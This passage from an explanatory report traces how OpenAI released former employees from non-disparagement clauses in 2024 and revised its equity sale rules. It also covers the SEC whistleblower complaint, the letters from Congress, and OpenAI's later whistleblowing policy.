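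The Decoder's longer quotation makes Markov's reasoning clearer. It begins, "This course of events led me to believe", referring to Altman's denial and the later appearance of his signature. Markov is therefore a witness to what Altman told the staff. His only quoted evidence of what Altman knew is the published agreement, which everyone else had also seen. The inference that Altman knew the terms because he signed the agreement is weak, and including it in a court filing doesn't strengthen it.

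Markov's account calls for some caution because by 2025 he was working at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. But he told Goldman, "I actually stand to lose a lot of money" if Musk won, because a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so it is hard to see a financial motive for inventing the meeting. OpenAI did not comment directly on what he had written about Altman, and said instead that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere".

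The court never considered whether Markov was right. On 1 May 2025, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers (2025) refused the former employees permission to file their brief, explaining in a footnote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. At that stage she was deciding whether Musk's allegations, if true, would amount to valid legal claims, and testimony about a staff meeting could not help her decide that. Her refusal is not evidence that Markov was dishonest, but it also meant that OpenAI did not have to answer his accusation before she ruled on the motions.

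## What did OpenAI change, and what did it leave in place?

Altman first offered help in his post of 18 May 2024, but former employees had to contact him individually. On 22 May, when Vox published the internal documents, OpenAI told Piper that it was contacting former employees who had signed a standard exit agreement, to release them from their promise not to disparage the company. It also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

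OpenAI promised these former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity either. The promise covered people who had signed and later criticised the company, whom Altman's post had left out. Piper called the statement "a huge step forward", but also wanted OpenAI to promise never to stop anyone from selling units because they had refused to sign or had criticised the company.

On 23 May OpenAI sent former employees a memo and told current staff about the change. The company wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). CNBC also quoted OpenAI's acknowledgment that the recipient "may have been informed" that keeping the units required signing a general release. That wording was coy, since OpenAI had stated the requirement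 on the first page of its own separation letter.

### What the emails released people from

The wording of OpenAI's emails varied. Several recipients compared theirs in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post that invited former employees to say publicly if they were free to speak. One version read "OpenAI does not intend to enforce the Agreement". That wording covers the whole release, including the duty to keep its terms secret.

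A former employee from 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, received a narrower email that lifted only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms (the latter usually restrict recruiting a former employer's staff or approaching its clients). The secrecy clause still seemed to apply, so this person did not feel able to announce the release publicly and asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission to mention it, which the department gave.

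Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, which evaluates AI models, also got a partial release. OpenAI told her by email that it would free her from the same two terms and did not intend to enforce similar terms in other documents she had signed. She noted that her original agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both parties, so she could not tell what legal force the email had.

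If OpenAI only says that it does not intend to enforce the non-disparagement clause, the clause stays in the contract and OpenAI could later change its mind. Amending the contract with the former employee would remove the clause. The practical difference is probably smaller than it sounds, because arbitrators and courts are reluctant to let a company punish someone for believing its written assurance. A former employee who relied on the email and then criticised OpenAI would therefore have a good defence. Barnes had also received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But even a good defence costs money, so a cautious person might reasonably have wanted a signed amendment.

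### Mutual clauses and confidential information

OpenAI made an exception for people whose non-disparagement clause was "mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage them. The clause in the standard General Release bound only the employee, so the exception did not affect ordinary signers. It mattered for senior people who had negotiated their own terms. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that the exception covered Sutskever and probably the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI. Hilton guessed that it covered the original Anthropic group and perhaps a handful of others.

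A mutual clause is fairer than a one-sided one, since each party gets something for its silence. But the people most likely to have one are former executives, who are also most likely to know how OpenAI's leaders made decisions. OpenAI could have released them while still keeping its own promise not to disparage them.

The memo also left in place the separate duty to protect confidential information, which Barnes considered a bigger obstacle than the non-disparagement clause. She reasoned that confidentiality already covered anything a person observed inside the company, so the promise not to disparage mattered only for criticism based on public information. That probably goes a little too far, because an opinion such as "I no longer trust the management" need not reveal a secret. Still, the memo would have helped someone who wanted to describe a particular safety decision much less than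 someone who wanted to express a low opinion of Altman.

### Did OpenAI reach everyone?

Hilton confirmed publicly that OpenAI had released him, and said he believed he was in the same category as most former employees. Andrew Carr confirmed his own release too. Kokotajlo had never signed the exit agreement, so he had nothing to be released from. The important part of the memo for him was the assurance about vested units.

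*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former staff and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. It raised particular concern about people who had moved into AI policy or safety testing, including senior staff at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, because someone bound not to criticise OpenAI might have trouble assessing it honestly. Hilton thought the paper exaggerated the problem, since most of those jobs did not involve disparaging companies.

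The figure of 500 is an upper estimate, because several people on the original list, including Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute, replied that they had never signed. The figure of five is a poor measure of how many people OpenAI had released, because most people don't want to announce a dispute with a former employer.

Piper had better evidence. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the memo all later told her that OpenAI had released them, as did many others. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email, except people with mutual clauses. Those who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, but OpenAI released them if they asked. Her sources were not a random sample, since they were willing to talk to a journalist and anyone still bound had a reason to keep quiet. Even so, OpenAI would have struggled to hide a failure to release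 a large group after promising to, and would have gained little from it. OpenAI probably released nearly everyone with a standard agreement who had left since 2019.

### Who could sell, and how much

The memo protected the units but did not promise that their owners could sell them. In late May a former employee wrote to ask OpenAI whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers "under any circumstances", and whether it would force former employees to sell. He had received no answer when CNBC reported on the matter on 11 June.

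The second question worried former employees because, they told CNBC, they had to declare to the tax authorities that each grant of units was worth $0 when they received it. The Aestas agreement allowed OpenAI to buy them out at "Fair Market Value", and they wondered whether that could also be zero. A share in future profits can be worth nothing on the day of the grant and a great deal later, so the tax declaration was a weak basis for a buyout at zero. OpenAI said it had never required one. But the company had considerable control over the valuation, and people with millions at stake would not have wanted to risk a buyout at zero.

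Employees were also upset. One who resigned in early June wrote in an internal Slack channel that, after hearing the leaders' responses, "my trust in them has been completely broken". He tagged Altman and asked how anyone could trust him to develop powerful AI safely when he had failed at the more basic task of not threatening departing employees.

OpenAI changed the rules about a week after CNBC's first story. It published the new rules to equity holders through the software that manages their holdings (CNBC, *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*, 2024).

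| Rule | Before | From June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales limit | $10 million for current and $2 million for former employees in at least two rounds | The same limit for both |
| Former employees at competitors | Separate private transactions | The same offers as other former employees |
| Forced purchase at fair market value | Allowed at OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI will not enforce it and will revise the documents |

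The first change helped people with large holdings a lot. OpenAI had told staff it would try to hold about one tender offer a year. A former employee with $8 million of units would have needed four rounds, or roughly four years, to sell everything under the limit of $2 million a round, but only one round under the $10 million limit that current employees had.

OpenAI would still give current employees priority if holders wanted to sell more units than investors had agreed to buy. For example, investors might agree to buy $1 billion of units when current employees offer $900 million and former employees offer $300 million. If OpenAI filled all the current employees' orders first, former employees could sell only $100 million, a third of what they offered, even though everyone has the same limit. OpenAI did not say whether former employees could take part in "donation rounds", in which current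 staff could give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit.

In its June rules, OpenAI answered the former employee's question about forced sales but not his question about being excluded from selling. It had threatened that spring to exclude people who did not sign, and equal limits on sales would not help anyone it excluded.

OpenAI seems to have broadly followed the new rules. In the October 2025 sale, current and former employees sold in the same round, and The Decoder reported no lower limit for people who had left. This is consistent with equal treatment, but it does not show whether OpenAI would have let a critic who had refused to sign take part.

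### The complaint to the SEC

By July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, argued in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) that the agreements clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report securities violations, and might also break laws against obstructing justice. In a letter dated 1 July, the whistleblowers urged the SEC to investigate the old agreements and review OpenAI's attempts to reform them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024).

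The SEC rule at issue in the complaint forbids anyone, including a private company, from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. According to a later summary of the complaint's main allegations by Warren and Trahan (2024), a senator and a House member, OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, and employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Employees also allegedly had to keep the agreements themselves secret and give up payments that Congress had intended as a reward for whistleblowers.

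The General Release that Vox published supports some of these allegations more than others. The exception in paragraph 5 would make it hard to show that this version prohibited reports to the SEC. But the same paragraph ruled out any payment for such reports, and the SEC pays awards for tips that lead to large penalties, so the last allegation looks the strongest. The complaint also covered OpenAI's employment and non-disclosure agreements, which may have had different wording.

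The SEC has announced no finding or penalty against OpenAI over the agreements. It usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may never have opened one, may have closed one without action, or may still be investigating.

### Letters from Congress

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024), four Democrats and an independent, wrote to Altman on 22 July. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked whether it would remove any other terms that could penalise critics, such as its power to exclude employees from tender offers.

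Kwon replied on 31 July and promised that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except mutual ones, as NDTV reported. On the senators' other question, he repeated that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so, whatever people had signed. He did not say whether OpenAI could exclude a critic from a tender offer. This omission was odd, since the senators had named that power and OpenAI had already improved its rules on sales in June, so a plain commitment would have been easy to make.

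The next day Altman went further, writing on X that in May OpenAI had "voided" both the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that gave it the right to cancel vested equity, according to The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees" and updated its documents. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the May emails. OpenAI had then made an exception for mutual clauses, and in at least some emails it had said only that it did not intend to enforce an agreement. The company sent a second notice and revised its documents in July, which may explain the stronger language, but nobody outside the company could check this without seeing the papers.

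On 1 August, Charles Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked OpenAI for the updated agreements, records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigation. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records twice in July, and his office told The Washington Post that it had not received them. A week after Grassley's request, Warren and Trahan asked for copies of the May and July notices as well. They also asked which document would prevail if the employee handbook allowed staff to report to the government but a signed agreement restricted them.

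If OpenAI gave Congress the new exit agreement, neither side appears to have published it.

### OpenAI's exit terms since 2024

OpenAI did publish its whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, connects the decision to the outcry over the non-disparagement clauses. In the October 2024 version, OpenAI (2024) stated that it did not prohibit anyone from reporting concerns to the SEC or other agencies. In the clearer version of 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not notify the company first. That version also mentions reports to Congress and to California's attorney general, including reports of breaches of the state's frontier AI law. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated it the most comprehensive policy of its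 kind among frontier AI companies.

This directly addresses the complaint that employees needed OpenAI's consent before they could talk to the authorities. It does much less for the people at the centre of the 2024 episode. The policy covers employees, contractors and others working for OpenAI, but it covers former employees only where European law requires it. It treats unauthorised disclosures to the media as misconduct, and it does not mention exit agreements or vested equity. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI wrote that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects.

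The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own statements about its exit terms. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* (2026) reported that the company had removed its policy of making people sign non-disparagement agreements to keep vested equity. But in May 2024 OpenAI had promised only to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It may still ask people who leave to give up their legal claims, as many employers do, but if it keeps its word, those who refuse will not lose any vested units.

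The conduct of former employees is some independent evidence that the old threat is gone. Fortune reported that Hilton and Kokotajlo signed an open letter in 2025 opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure. Hilton's case is the stronger evidence because he had signed the release to keep his equity, and there is no sign that OpenAI tried to enforce the release against him.

OpenAI restructured in 2025 but has not published the terms that now govern employees' equity, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cancellation clauses in the Aestas agreement were deleted, replaced or carried over into new contracts. In December 2025 OpenAI told staff that new employees would no longer have to work for six months before any equity vested, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Someone who leaves after a few months may now have vested equity. OpenAI's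 promise not to cancel it rests on the company's public statements and on contracts that only insiders have seen.
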